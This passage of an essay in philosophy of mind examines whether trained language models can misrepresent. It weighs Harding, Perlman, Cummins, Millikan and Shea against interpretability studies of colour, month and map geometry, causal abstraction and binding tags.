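Here *p* is the true distribution over parts of speech, *g* is the probe's prediction, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Since "waltzes" is certainly a noun, the divergence is −log of the probability the probe gives to "noun". If the intervention raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the divergence falls from 1.61 to 0.11 (using natural logarithms). Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the vector, so the condition must hold for every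 probe that could plausibly stand in for them. The intervention must also leave information about other properties roughly unchanged. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the vector misrepresented "waltzes".

In practice, no one can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Harding therefore treats her definitions as ideals that experiments approach to different degrees.

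### Stipulating the task

The standard of error in the BERT example comes from outside the network. A grammarian can say that "waltzes" is a noun, and the people who built the test can say that the sentence is grammatical. The researcher does not need to find one of Cummins's intenders in BERT or work out what function its training gave it.

Harding compares *D* to Shea's task functions, but she stipulates it instead of looking for it, because language models are trained in several stages with different objectives and people use them for tasks that no one trained them to do. Stipulating the task also lets her set aside whether a model's states mean anything independently of human interpretation. She thinks researchers need a test either way. So unlike Egan, she does not deny that a network could have a standard of its own.

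The drawback is that the same vector can be an error relative to one task but not another. Suppose researchers instead scored BERT on how well it predicted the judgements of language learners who take "waltzes" for a verb. Correcting the vector would then make BERT's output worse, so the vector would not count as a misrepresentation, even though the network had not changed.

Harding's test can also miss mistakes. She says that misrepresentation usually, though not always, makes performance worse. But on her definition, a vector misrepresents a property only if correcting the vector improves the output. If BERT wrongly represented "waltzes" as a verb in a sentence that was ungrammatical for some other reason, its output could still be correct, and correcting the vector might not improve that output.

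*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes it less general, and so less useful in explanations. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, because it holds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. This may justify leaving misrepresentation out of a test for whether a network represents something, but explaining a particular failure still requires saying when a state is wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) does this when it applies Harding's criteria to a network that treats two different inputs as the same, and suggests that this misrepresentation may help explain why the network gives the wrong label.

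Assuming a task may not be the only way to make room for error. *Use and usability* (2026) describes two other assumptions that do so. The first is that some things matter more to the system than others. If faces matter more than objects that look like faces, a state that responds to both can misrepresent such an object as a face. The second is that information counts only if it is in a usable format, such as one from which a weighted sum can extract it. Even the best decoder of this kind will make some mistakes, which we could call misrepresentations. But the second assumption still requires a standard of error, because a decoder makes mistakes only relative to the labels it is supposed to recover, and someone has to choose those labels.

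### Perlman's argument against misrepresentation

In *Conceptual Flux*, Perlman (2000) reluctantly concludes that there is no misrepresentation. An earlier dissertation of the same title (1994) directs the argument at naturalistic theories, almost all of which hold that a vehicle's use fixes its content. "Use" here covers both what causes a vehicle and what the system does with it. If every use counts, the disjunction problem returns, and someone whose cow state is caused by a horse in the fog has not misused it. To allow for mistakes, a theory must leave some uses out. Leaving them out because they are mistakes would be circular, as Cummins objected to conceptual role theorists, and Perlman thinks that any other way of choosing will be arbitrary.

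In Dretske's early theory, a state's meaning depends only on what caused the state during a learning period. If a horse caused someone's "cow" state on the last day of learning, it would help to fix what the state means, but if it did so the next day, the state would be an error. It is hard to see why one day should make this difference.

The argument is less convincing against Millikan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that teleological theories derive norms of content from norms of function, which their proponents regard as descriptive. Millikan counts the uses that helped earlier organisms to survive, and her theory is not circular because we can identify these uses without first deciding which representations were true. Her choice is also not entirely arbitrary, because those uses explain why the mechanism exists. Even if her theory leaves open whether a bee dance is about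 nectar, sugar or food, a dance that points the wrong way is an error on any of these readings.

Perlman replaces error with a change of concept. On this view, when the person in the fog gets closer and says "that isn't a cow", they give up a concept that covered the horse and adopt one that does not. Perlman assesses concepts by how well they serve particular purposes, not by whether they are true. This explains why people revise their concepts after a failure, but it misdescribes many ordinary corrections. The person in the fog seems to keep the same concept of a cow throughout and to learn something about the animal.

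Perlman's argument applies to Cummins's account of targets, even though Cummins avoids it for content by saying that structure, rather than use, fixes content. Targets depend on the functions of intenders. Suppose an intender's function depended on everything it did. When the chess program stored a table of P3 as the position after M, storing P3 in that situation would be part of the intender's function. The target would then be P3, and there would be no error. Cummins therefore has to exclude some of what an intender does without first assuming which of its products are errors.

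Cummins can appeal to design or natural selection, but so can Millikan. If that answer works for targets, it is hard to see why it could not also work for content. If it fails, Cummins's only advantage over Millikan is that his maps and tables would still have contents, though none of them would be in error.

### A network without a task

Suppose a language model's activation vectors put Lyon north of Paris, and nobody has yet asked it about geography. For Egan, there is no error about the world until someone is trying to explain one of the model's abilities, such as answering questions about French cities. Her theory therefore doesn't need a natural relation that fixes content. If the model later sends a traveller the wrong way, she can explain this by describing how the vectors affected its output and where Lyon actually is. But she gives up the claim that the vectors were already wrong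 before anyone tried to explain what the model does.

Harding's test requires someone to choose a task first. Once a researcher sets a geography quiz, the test can provide evidence that the vector for Lyon caused a wrong answer. This is an advantage over theories that offer no experiment. But the test cannot show whether the quiz measures anything the network was already supposed to do. On Perlman's view, even setting the quiz would not make the vectors false. He avoids having to explain where norms of truth come from, but he loses the distinction between accuracy and effectiveness that Cummins drew with the example of the field mouse.

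This model's engineers also set it a task, in a sense, when they chose a loss function to score its predictions of text. If the vector for Lyon leads to bad predictions about France, the output is wrong by that standard, whatever later researchers decide to study. Calling the vector itself wrong requires a further argument. A network with random weights would lack even the standard for outputs. Shea would agree with Egan that nothing in such a network was yet a mistake, although he would expect this to change if the network began to learn from its successes.

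## Does structure alone settle what a network state represents?

To judge whether a network's vectors put Lyon in the wrong place, we first need to know what the vectors represent. Cummins holds that their structure determines this, however the network uses them. Trained networks are a good test of his claim because researchers can measure their structure exactly, but the same measurements often fit more than one thing the vectors could represent.

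### Colours and colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared how language models arrange colour words with how people see colours. The models had learned only from text. For the human side, the researchers used CIELAB, a space in which the distance between two points measures how different two colours look. They took 18 common colour terms and checked whether similarities between the terms had the same order in both spaces. One such comparison is whether violet is closer to purple than to olive. The score was Kendall's τ:

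τ = (comparisons that agree − comparisons that disagree) / all comparisons

The best layer of BERT scored 0.24 when the colour words appeared in simple sentences of a fixed form, which means about 62 per cent of the comparisons agreed. But fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and even a table of how often words occur together scored up to 0.17. The language models had a slightly clearer lead on a second measure, which tested how well a weighted sum could predict colours from vectors. Still, simple word co-occurrence accounts for much of the match.

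Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses this case to raise a general problem. The activations may mirror the colours, or they may mirror the statistics of colour words, such as which other words tend to occur near "turquoise". These statistics roughly mirror the colours, so anything that matches one will tend to match the other. The activations could therefore match the colours only because they match the word statistics.

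Whether a vector is in error can depend on what it is supposed to represent. Suppose a model's vector for "navy" is far from its vector for "blue" because people often use "navy" to talk about warships. The vector is wrong as a representation of how navy looks, but it may be exactly right as a representation of how people use the word.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that findings about colour and direction show that language models meet the structural condition on representation. The models probably do meet it, but the condition is too weak to settle whether their vectors represent colours or colour words, since the same vectors would meet it for both.

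### How text comes to mirror the world

Research on the months of the year helps to explain why the two structures are so hard to separate. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a measure of how strongly two words attract each other in text:

M(i, j) ≈ log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word. If two words occur together only as often as chance would predict, M is 0. If they do so twice as often, M is about 0.69. For two months, M depends almost entirely on the gap between them, so it is about the same for January and February as for November and December. Karkada and colleagues proved that when this holds, a simple word-embedding model will place month number *m*, in its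 two leading dimensions, at a point proportional to

(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

These points form a circle, and the researchers found a similar circle in large language models. A model can therefore learn a circular representation of the calendar without contact with the seasons. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends this approach to other symmetries, including those of the chords in Bach's chorales.

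But the text has this pattern because the seasons affect what people write, which in turn shapes the vectors. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that carry information about the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite.

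Knowing where a match came from does not settle which match a system relies on. A tracing of a street map matches both the map and the town. Someone using the tracing to find a street relies on its match with the town, while someone using it to check a printer's work relies on its match with the map.

The same question arises for places. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that linear probes could predict places' coordinates from Llama-2 models' activations. They concluded that modern language models have the basic ingredients of a world model. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each place's name. Prediction accuracy was measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.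 Predictions from the word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Gurnee and Tegmark's probes.

The language models do have a lead, but Barenholtz found that it came mostly from putting places in the right country. Always guessing the average location for a place's country would score about 0.96. Within countries, the predictions of a Llama-2 probe correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude). Words can reveal a country or region without stating any coordinates. For instance, the names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places had vectors closer to those of American universities' names.

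The neat match between the vectors for Paris, Lyon and Marseille and the map of France is therefore an idealisation, at least for a small model from 2023. Barenholtz argues that a successful probe cannot distinguish a map from a rich set of word associations, but he does not conclude that language models lack maps.

### Distance, direction and order

Even if we knew that the circle of months was about the calendar and not words, its content would depend on which relation between the vectors we chose. We can picture the circle as a clock face with January at the top and July at the bottom.

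The straight-line distance between two points mirrors how far apart their months are in the year. On a circle of radius 1, December and January are 0.52 apart, while January and July are 2 apart. Height on the clock face instead mirrors roughly how wintry a month is in the northern hemisphere. April and October have the same height, although they are on opposite sides of the circle. The order of the points around the circle mirrors which month follows which. None of these relations gives the usual numbering from 1 for January to 12 for December, because that numbering puts two neighbouring months at opposite ends of a line.

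Researchers have to make similar choices about the world. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to predict the locations of cities from the activations of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Some probes treated latitude and longitude as ordinary numbers, so a city at 179° east counted as 358 degrees from one at 179° west, though they are only 2 degrees apart on the globe. Other probes used distances over the Earth's surface. From the same GPT-Neo activations, the second method produced a map on which the outlines of China and the United States were faintly visible, while the first produced shapeless blobs.

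The choice of distance measure does not always matter so much. When Chen and colleagues compared distances between countries with distances between GPT-Neo's activations, three measures of distance in the network gave almost the same modest score, with an average τ of 0.20 to 0.21. But they also found that more flexible probes predicted locations better than linear ones, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had found little difference. How good a match looks can therefore depend on how flexible a mapping the researcher allows.

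### Mappings that find structure anywhere

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens to *causal abstraction* when that freedom has no limit. Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. A researcher proposes a mapping between parts of the network's state and the algorithm's variables, then tests it by swapping values between inputs.

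One task is to look at four items and say whether the first pair and the second pair are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. For A, A, B, C, the answer is no because only the first pair matches. Suppose the algorithm has a variable that records whether the first pair matches. In D, E, F, F, the first pair does not match, so if we insert the variable's value from that input while the algorithm is processing A, A, B, C, both pairs count as unmatched and the answer becomes yes. If the corresponding swap inside the network also changes its answer to yes, the mapping passes one test. The mapping's score is the proportion of such tests that it passes.

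Sutter and colleagues proved that a mapping with a perfect score always exists, for any algorithm that solves the task, if:

1. the set of possible inputs is countable (it can be put in a numbered list);
2. different inputs always produce different activation vectors in every layer;
3. every layer has some activation vector that would lead to each possible output;
4. the network has enough suitably ordered parts to pair with the algorithm's variables;
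5. the network solves the task.

Roughly, the second condition lets a complicated enough mapping recover the input that produced a vector, and so the value the algorithm's variable should have. The third ensures that after a swap, the mapping can produce a vector from which the later layers give the required answer. The mapping can therefore perform the computation that the researcher wanted to find in the network.

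The theorem does not cover untrained networks, because they do not solve the task, but the experiments tested them too. On the task with two pairs, a flexible mapping scored over 80 per cent in a network with random weights. On another task, completing sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a coin to", flexible mappings scored almost perfectly on untrained language models, which had learned nothing about names or giving.

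Sutter and colleagues also found limits to this. A mapping did badly when they tested it on names that had not been used to fit it. Mappings that only rotated or reflected the activation vectors scored almost perfectly only after the model had finished training. The researchers leaned towards such linear mappings but said they could not formally justify the preference.

This result also affects theories that define exploitation through interventions, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski do. Sutter and colleagues intervened on the networks, and the outputs changed as the algorithm predicted. An intervention is therefore good evidence that a network uses a structure only if the mapping behind the intervention is simple or also works on cases that weren't used to choose it.

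### Sensitivity and success

Williams proposes two tests to narrow down the candidates, based on Shea's conditions for an exploited correspondence. *Causal sensitivity* requires later processing to respond to the relation inside the network. Shea imagines neurons whose slight differences in colour happen to mirror something in the world. The colours would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. *Success relevance* requires the system's success to depend on how well the relation inside the network matches something outside it. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids does not explain how the frog catches flies.

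His main evidence for causal sensitivity comes from *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023). They gave GPT2-Medium, a small language model, the capital of France as an example and then asked it for the capital of Poland. Each layer of the model adds a vector to a running total. Up to layer 18 the total corresponded to "Poland", but at layer 19 the model added a vector that turned it into "Warsaw".

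The researchers then took this vector from the question about Poland and put it into an unrelated context, a nonsense pattern of repeated words that the model would normally have continued with "China". When the vector replaced what several of the later layers would have added, the model favoured "Beijing" instead. Across many countries, the correct capital rose on average from about 10th to about 3rd in the model's ranking of possible next words, and came top in 21.3 per cent of cases.

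The vector had no real effect in about 37 per cent of cases, and the model usually still favoured the country's name. Similar vectors that capitalised words or put verbs into the past tense failed much less often (4 per cent and 19 per cent, respectively). Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model only weakly associated some countries with their capitals, especially countries that rarely appeared in its training text. They also found that the mechanism worked only for one-to-one relations.

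These results show that a shift in one direction can take the model from many different countries to their capitals. Williams speculates that the model works out the shift from "France" to "Paris" and applies it to "Poland". That would show sensitivity to a relation between vectors, but the experiment does not show that the model does this. Nor does it show whether the shift corresponds to the relation between countries and capitals or to a pattern in how people use their names. The model's failures with rarely mentioned countries are consistent with the shift corresponding to a pattern in text, but also with the model having learned too little about those countries.

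On success relevance, Williams cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues. They gave GPT-Neo a city's name followed by "is located in the country of", and shifted the activation vector for the name so that their probe placed the city closer to its true coordinates or farther away. Moving the probe's estimate closer raised the model's accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, but moving it farther away lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero.

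The shifts towards the truth helped little, even though these figures imply that the model had been getting only about half the countries right. This casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the benefit was small because the model was already performing close to its best. Its errors do not seem to have come from poor coordinates. The large drop is also hard to interpret, because a shift away from the truth has no natural stopping point and may damage other information in the vector.

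A more specific test gives better evidence. When the researchers shifted the vector for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, though not by enough to change the final answer. General damage from the shift would be unlikely to raise the scores of South American countries in particular. However, the scores came from a separate classifier that the researchers trained on the model's last layer, not from the model's own output.

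### Strengthening each match separately

Chen and colleagues varied only the match with the world. Williams proposes to strengthen the match with the world and the match with text separately, and compare how much each change helps. This requires cases where the patterns in text differ from those in the world. For instance, writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra.

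The experiment could also use distances. Lyon is closer to Marseille than to Paris, but suppose French newspapers mention Lyon more often with Paris. Researchers could make one version of a model in which Lyon's vector is closer to Marseille's, and another in which it is closer to Paris's. They would make changes of the same size for thousands of cities and see which version performed better. If the version that fits the map did better, that would suggest the model relies on its match with the actual distances. The right measure of performance depends on how the model was trained. Williams argues that models like GPT-Neo, which learned only to predict text, should be judged by how well they predict text, not by whether their answers about countries are true.

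This is a good experiment, but even if the map did better, that would not rule out every structure based on text. "Text statistics" can mean anything from how often two words occur together to every pattern a language model could learn. Researchers would have to pick one such structure to compare with the map, and a richer one might have done better than the map. Barenholtz similarly notes that his fixed word vectors show only the minimum that word associations can achieve.

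Two later experiments address causal sensitivity more directly than Merullo and colleagues did, although neither compares the world with text in this way. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle and could in principle find the answer by moving halfway round.

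The researchers showed this by moving activations between prompts. When they inserted the relevant part of the model's state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the state from the question about August into an unrelated sum, it tended to answer 14 (or sometimes 114). The model also distinguished 9 from 21 at this stage, although both lead to September and would be the same point on the circle. The circle for the answer became detectable only in later layers, after the model had done the addition.

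The number states have their own structure, with features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, and changing these features changed the model's answers. So the model uses geometry here, but not the circle we would expect from the calendar. That circle may still have a role in other tasks.

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a structure that was not in their training data. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and showed the models the words along a long random walk between neighbouring squares. The models' activations came to reflect the grid's layout. The researchers then gave the models examples of a simple rule, such as "move two squares down", and asked them to apply it to a new word.

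On a grid of 16 squares, the models were right only about 40 per cent of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some scored over 75 per cent, so they could learn the rule but struggled to get the positions from their own activations. This may be partly because the structure faded, since the activations for the same words mirrored the grid less closely when the words appeared in the examples of the rule. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* in a context if it plays no causal role in the model's response there.

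### How the three theories interpret the results

On Shea's theory, the untrained networks represent nothing, however well some mapping fits them, because they have no task functions. When the trained Llama model does the addition task, its circle of months represents nothing about the calendar, because the addition does not depend on it. The number states are much better candidates for representations. The models also do not exploit the grid in the random walks when their task is to apply the rule, although they may exploit it when they predict the next step of the walk.

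The colour vectors are a harder case for Shea's account. He favours the match that explains success most directly, as with the rat's place cells. If a model's task is to predict text, the statistics of colour words seem to explain its success more directly than the colours do. Williams replies that a model might predict text by first representing the facts. To continue a speech by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the real capital and then replace it with a plausible mistake. The match with the world would then help explain the model's success, even though the task concerns only text.

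Millikan would look for the consumer and the rule by which it reads the state. Feucht and colleagues come close to identifying a consumer, because they traced the addition to 28 neurons in a single layer. At that stage the model treats August as 8, so on Millikan's view the state being read would represent August's place in the usual numbering of the months. A different part of the model might read the vector for the same word as a point on the circle. The same vector, with the same structure, could then have different contents for different consumers.

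Cummins would say that the vectors represent everything they match. The circle represents the calendar whether or not the model uses it to add, and the grid has what he and his colleagues call unexploited content. He can also accept that the colour vectors represent both colours and word statistics, as he accepted that the Autobot's card represents many things.

The results from untrained networks are a more serious problem for Cummins, because they confirm that unrestricted mappings leave almost no room for error. But the same research suggests a reply he did not have in his exchange with Millikan. He could count only simple mappings that also work on new cases. This restriction would exclude the mappings that failed on new names, and it does not depend on how the network uses its vectors. It also allows for an error about a single city. If a linear mapping that places the other French cities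 correctly puts Lyon north of Paris, the vectors do not match France.

However, this restriction does not solve the problem of the upside-down card. Suppose a network places every French city correctly except that north and south are reversed, so that its later layers treat Marseille as the most northerly. A probe with weights *w* will give reversed latitudes, but one with weights −*w* will give correct ones. The two mappings are equally simple and work equally well on new cities. So Cummins still cannot say that the vectors themselves are upside down without appealing to how the later layers use them.

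## Can content and target be separated inside a trained network?

Cummins can point to a variable such as CURRENT_POSITION because a programmer wrote it. Nobody writes the variables of a trained network, so anyone looking for an intender there has to find something that functions like one. A network would have something similar if vectors with different contents could fill one role, the same vector could fill different roles, and the role determined what later layers used the vector to represent. This would be only part of an intender, because Cummins also requires the mechanism to have the function of representing its target.

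### A transfer test

One way to look for separate content and target roles is to run a network on one text, record an activation vector, and insert it into a run on another text. If the vector carries what is said, but what it is said about depends on where the vector is inserted (or on some tag that later layers use), then content and target are separate. This test applies Cummins's idea, but the researchers whose experiments fit it were studying *binding*, how a model keeps track of which attribute belongs to which thing.

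Suppose we give a model the text "Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand." When we ask for Alice's city, it outputs "Paris". We then run the model on a second text, "Carol lives in the capital of Peru. Dan lives in the capital of Japan." We replace the vector at "France" with the one at "Peru" and ask about Alice again. If the vector carries only a country, the answer should be "Lima". If it carries the whole claim that Carol lives in Peru, the model should have no good answer about Alice. If later layers ignore the vector, the answer should still be "Paris".

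Now suppose the model gives the name and the country in the first sentence one tag, gives those in the second sentence another, and answers by finding the country whose tag matches the name's. It should then answer as follows:

| Change to the first run | Alice's city | Bob's city |
|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Bangkok |
| Peru's vector replaces France's | Lima | Bangkok |
| Carol's vector replaces Alice's | No clear answer (but Carol's is Paris) | Bangkok |
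| The two countries exchange places but keep their tags | Paris | Bangkok |
| The two countries exchange tags | Bangkok | Paris |
| The two names exchange tags | Bangkok | Paris |
| Both pairs exchange tags | Paris | Bangkok |

### Binding tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, made changes of these kinds in the language model LLaMA-30b. They held the vectors at the other words of the text fixed, so that a change could not spread before the model reached the question. When they replaced a country's vector, the model placed the person in that sentence in the new country's capital and kept the other person in the same place as before. The model had to work out the capital, so it was not just repeating a copied word.

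They also altered the part of the computation that encodes word order, so that the two countries appeared to swap places. The answers barely changed, so this model ties France to Alice mostly through something in the vectors, not through the words' positions in the text.

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that each country's vector is a sum:

vector = *f*(country) + *b*(tag)

They isolated the tags by averaging the difference between second-country and first-country vectors over 500 samples. The countries varied from text to text, so their contributions roughly cancelled, leaving *b*(2) − *b*(1). Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's swaps the tags without changing the countries.

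Before any change, at least 99 per cent of the model's answers matched the text (after a correction for its general preference for some answers). Exchanging only the countries' tags or only the names' tags reduced this to 3 per cent or less, while exchanging both pairs brought it back to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

This is good evidence that the two factors vary independently in this model. The model can pair any country with either Alice or Bob. Cummins's argument from error depends on this kind of independence.

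The tags also seem fairly general. In texts with three people, the researchers replaced the tags with ones estimated from a task about coloured shapes, and the model was still right 71 per cent of the time. It scored 88 per cent with tags from the original task and about 30 per cent, roughly chance, with no tags.

### Pointers and payloads

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how a larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, looks up an answer. They used stories about two characters, neither of whom can see what the other does. In a simplified version, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

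The researchers call the process a *lookback*. The model makes two copies of some reference information, such as whether a drink came first or second. It stores one copy, the *address*, with the information it will need, the *payload*. It places the other copy, the *pointer*, where it has to produce an answer. The model then uses attention, the operation that lets it draw on its vectors for earlier words, to find the address that matches the pointer and retrieve the payload.

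To find the pointer, they used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The question is the same, but the answer is now the first drink in the story instead of the second. They copied the vector at the colon just before the answer from this story's run into the original run. The model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases when they did this after layer 56, and "beer" when they did it between layers 34 and 52.

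"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories. The natural explanation is that the earlier vector contained something like *the first drink* rather than a specific drink, and the model then looked this up in the original story. In the chess program, this would be like making LOOK-AHEAD read CURRENT_POSITION when it should have read POSITION_AFTER_M.

This mistake has the form Cummins describes. The vector for beer is accurate about Bob's bottle, but the model used it to answer a question about Carla's cup. The researchers caused the error deliberately, so it shows that such errors are possible in a network but not how often they happen without intervention.

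*Context Is King* (2026) also found that the layer matters. In its task, the prompt sets an order of items, and the model has to find the item a certain number of steps after another. In roughly the first fifth of the layers, inserting an item's vector one word away from its proper place still changed the answer. By about 45 per cent of the way through the layers, the vector had an effect only in its proper place. A transfer test on the earliest layers might therefore find a content that the model has not yet applied to anything.

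### When the pointer depends on the answer

In these short texts, the tags mostly record the order in which things were mentioned. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that order is not enough in longer lists. In their main example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the vector at the end of the second prompt into the first run, just before the model looked up its answer. The result depends on what that vector contains:

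| What the vector contains | Answer in the first run |
|---|---|
| The position of the pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer word (pie) | pie |

All three patterns appeared across nine models from three families. In lists of 20 groups, each with three related items instead of two, position predicted answers well for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. For one small model, a formula combining all three patterns predicted the probabilities of the possible answers with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Position alone scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 from treating every answer as equally likely.

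The researchers tested whether the copied vector was a pointer to "pie" or the answer itself. They changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, a word that did not appear in the first text. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. So the earlier vector was a pointer that still needed a matching word in the text.

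This pointer doesn't fit the comparison with variables very well. The name CURRENT_POSITION is the same whatever table the program stores there, but a pointer to "pie" already depends on what Ann loves. Such a pointer carries information about the content it selects. The pointer and the content are still distinct, because the pointer can't produce the answer by itself, but they don't vary independently.

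### Boxes that exchange their contents

A text can also change which item belongs to which container. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used prompts in which box R contains a rabbit, box S a sock and box T a toy, followed by an instruction to swap the items in R and S. A model might give the sock R's tag as soon as it reads the instruction, or it might leave the tags unchanged and look in a different place when asked about R.

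The evidence favours the second explanation. Oh and Demberg copied vectors from another run either just after the instruction or at the point where the answer begins. The earlier copy had only a local effect on the box in the question. The later one had a stronger effect that was consistent whichever box the question was about.

They also found a small group of attention heads (the units that carry out attention) that select where to look. In Gemma-2-9B, they took these heads' attention pattern from a run in which the answer was the first object in the list and imposed it on the original run. The score for "rabbit", the first object in the original list, rose by 6.79. In a control, they took the pattern from a run that differed from the original only in its objects, and the score for that run's answer, "egg", rose by only 0.26. The pattern therefore carried information about where to look,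 but almost none about which object was there.

Attention compares a *query* vector at the current word with a *key* vector at each earlier word. If the heads work by matching tags, changing the tag in the query should redirect their attention, and changing the keys to match should restore it. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the query redirected most of the attention in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 12 per cent when both were changed and 6 per cent for random changes. In two Llama models, changing both still had a clear effect, so tag matching may not fully explain the results there.

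After the swap, the rabbit's vector still seems to have R's original tag. The model nevertheless outputs that R contains the sock, because its later processing accounts for the swap. Someone who looked only at the tags would therefore be mistaken in concluding that the model represents the rabbit as being in R. If anything in this model resembles an intender, it is the tag together with the process that looks it up, not the tag alone.

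### How training produces tags

These models learned to use tags without anyone specifying them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct answer is "tall". Changing the tags switched the answer every time, both in a network with the design used for language models and in a simpler one without attention. The answer switched only 44 per cent of the time when each word had appeared in training only as a name or only as an attribute, and 23 per cent of the time when the vocabulary had just five words.

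In another of their tasks, networks had to continue a pattern, for example by repeating either the first or the second of two new words, depending on an earlier example. Networks trained on 100 words and two patterns learned the task, but changing the internal variable for the pattern switched only 5 per cent of their answers. Networks trained on ten patterns also learned the task, and the same change switched 95 per cent of their answers. Correct answers therefore do not establish that a network has a separate state that researchers can exchange in this way.

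The kind of tag a model uses also depends on its training. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that training a model on images shifted it from mainly using position towards matching the thing named in the question.

### Is the tag part of the content?

The most natural objection is that the transfer test separates one content from another rather than content from target. Perhaps one part of the vector represents France and the other *the first person mentioned*.

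Some evidence supports this. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes attributes as lying in a grid indexed by entity and relation. Moving an attribute's vector gradually across the grid changed the model's predicted attribute at the boundaries between cells. Feng and Steinhardt found that their tags also have a geometry, in which the model confuses nearby tags but can tell distant ones apart. If relations among the tags mirror the arrangement of people and facts in the text, Cummins's own definition implies that the tags represent that arrangement.

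Cummins can accept this. In an ordinary computer, the address of a stored value is a number that a program can store, calculate and get wrong, but it still determines which location the program reads. A tag could likewise represent the first person mentioned and help to fix the target of the country representation attached to it. But Cummins cannot say that the tag fixes the target simply by representing it, because he holds that a vehicle cannot specify its own target. The boxes case supports him, because the rabbit's tag apparently stayed the same while the model's use of it changed.

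But the results fit Collins's theory equally well. He would treat the tag as the part of the state's content that picks out a subject, like the mast that shows which ship has yellow fever. The swaps show that the subject and what the model represents about it can vary separately, which both philosophers accept.

### One vector with both factors

In LLaMA-30b, the same vector contains both the country and its tag. If someone copied Thailand's vector over France's and kept Thailand's tag, the result should still be about Bob. The simplest version of the transfer test would then suggest that content and target always move together, even though exchanging the tags shows that they can be separated.

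Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give a more general account of how one vector can hold several such pairs. They multiply each *filler* (such as a country) by a *role* (such as being first) and add up the results. As a toy example, let France be (2, 1), Thailand be (1, 3), the first role be (1, 0) and the second be (0, 1). The sum is a small table:

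| | First role | Second role |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 2 | 1 |
| Second number | 1 | 3 |

Multiplying the table by (1, 0) recovers (2, 1), the vector for France. Swapping the roles swaps the columns. Real role vectors would spread each filler over the whole table, but a suitable multiplication can still recover it if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Zhang and McCoy fitted sums of this kind to models' vectors for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The sums accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in three language models and more than 90 per cent in three models designed to produce sentence vectors.

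So two factors can share a vector and still be separable, though it may be less clear how much of the vector belongs to each. Feng and Steinhardt could estimate only the differences between tags, because adding the same amount to every tag and subtracting it from every country would leave all the vectors unchanged. Such a shift wouldn't affect the result of swapping tags.

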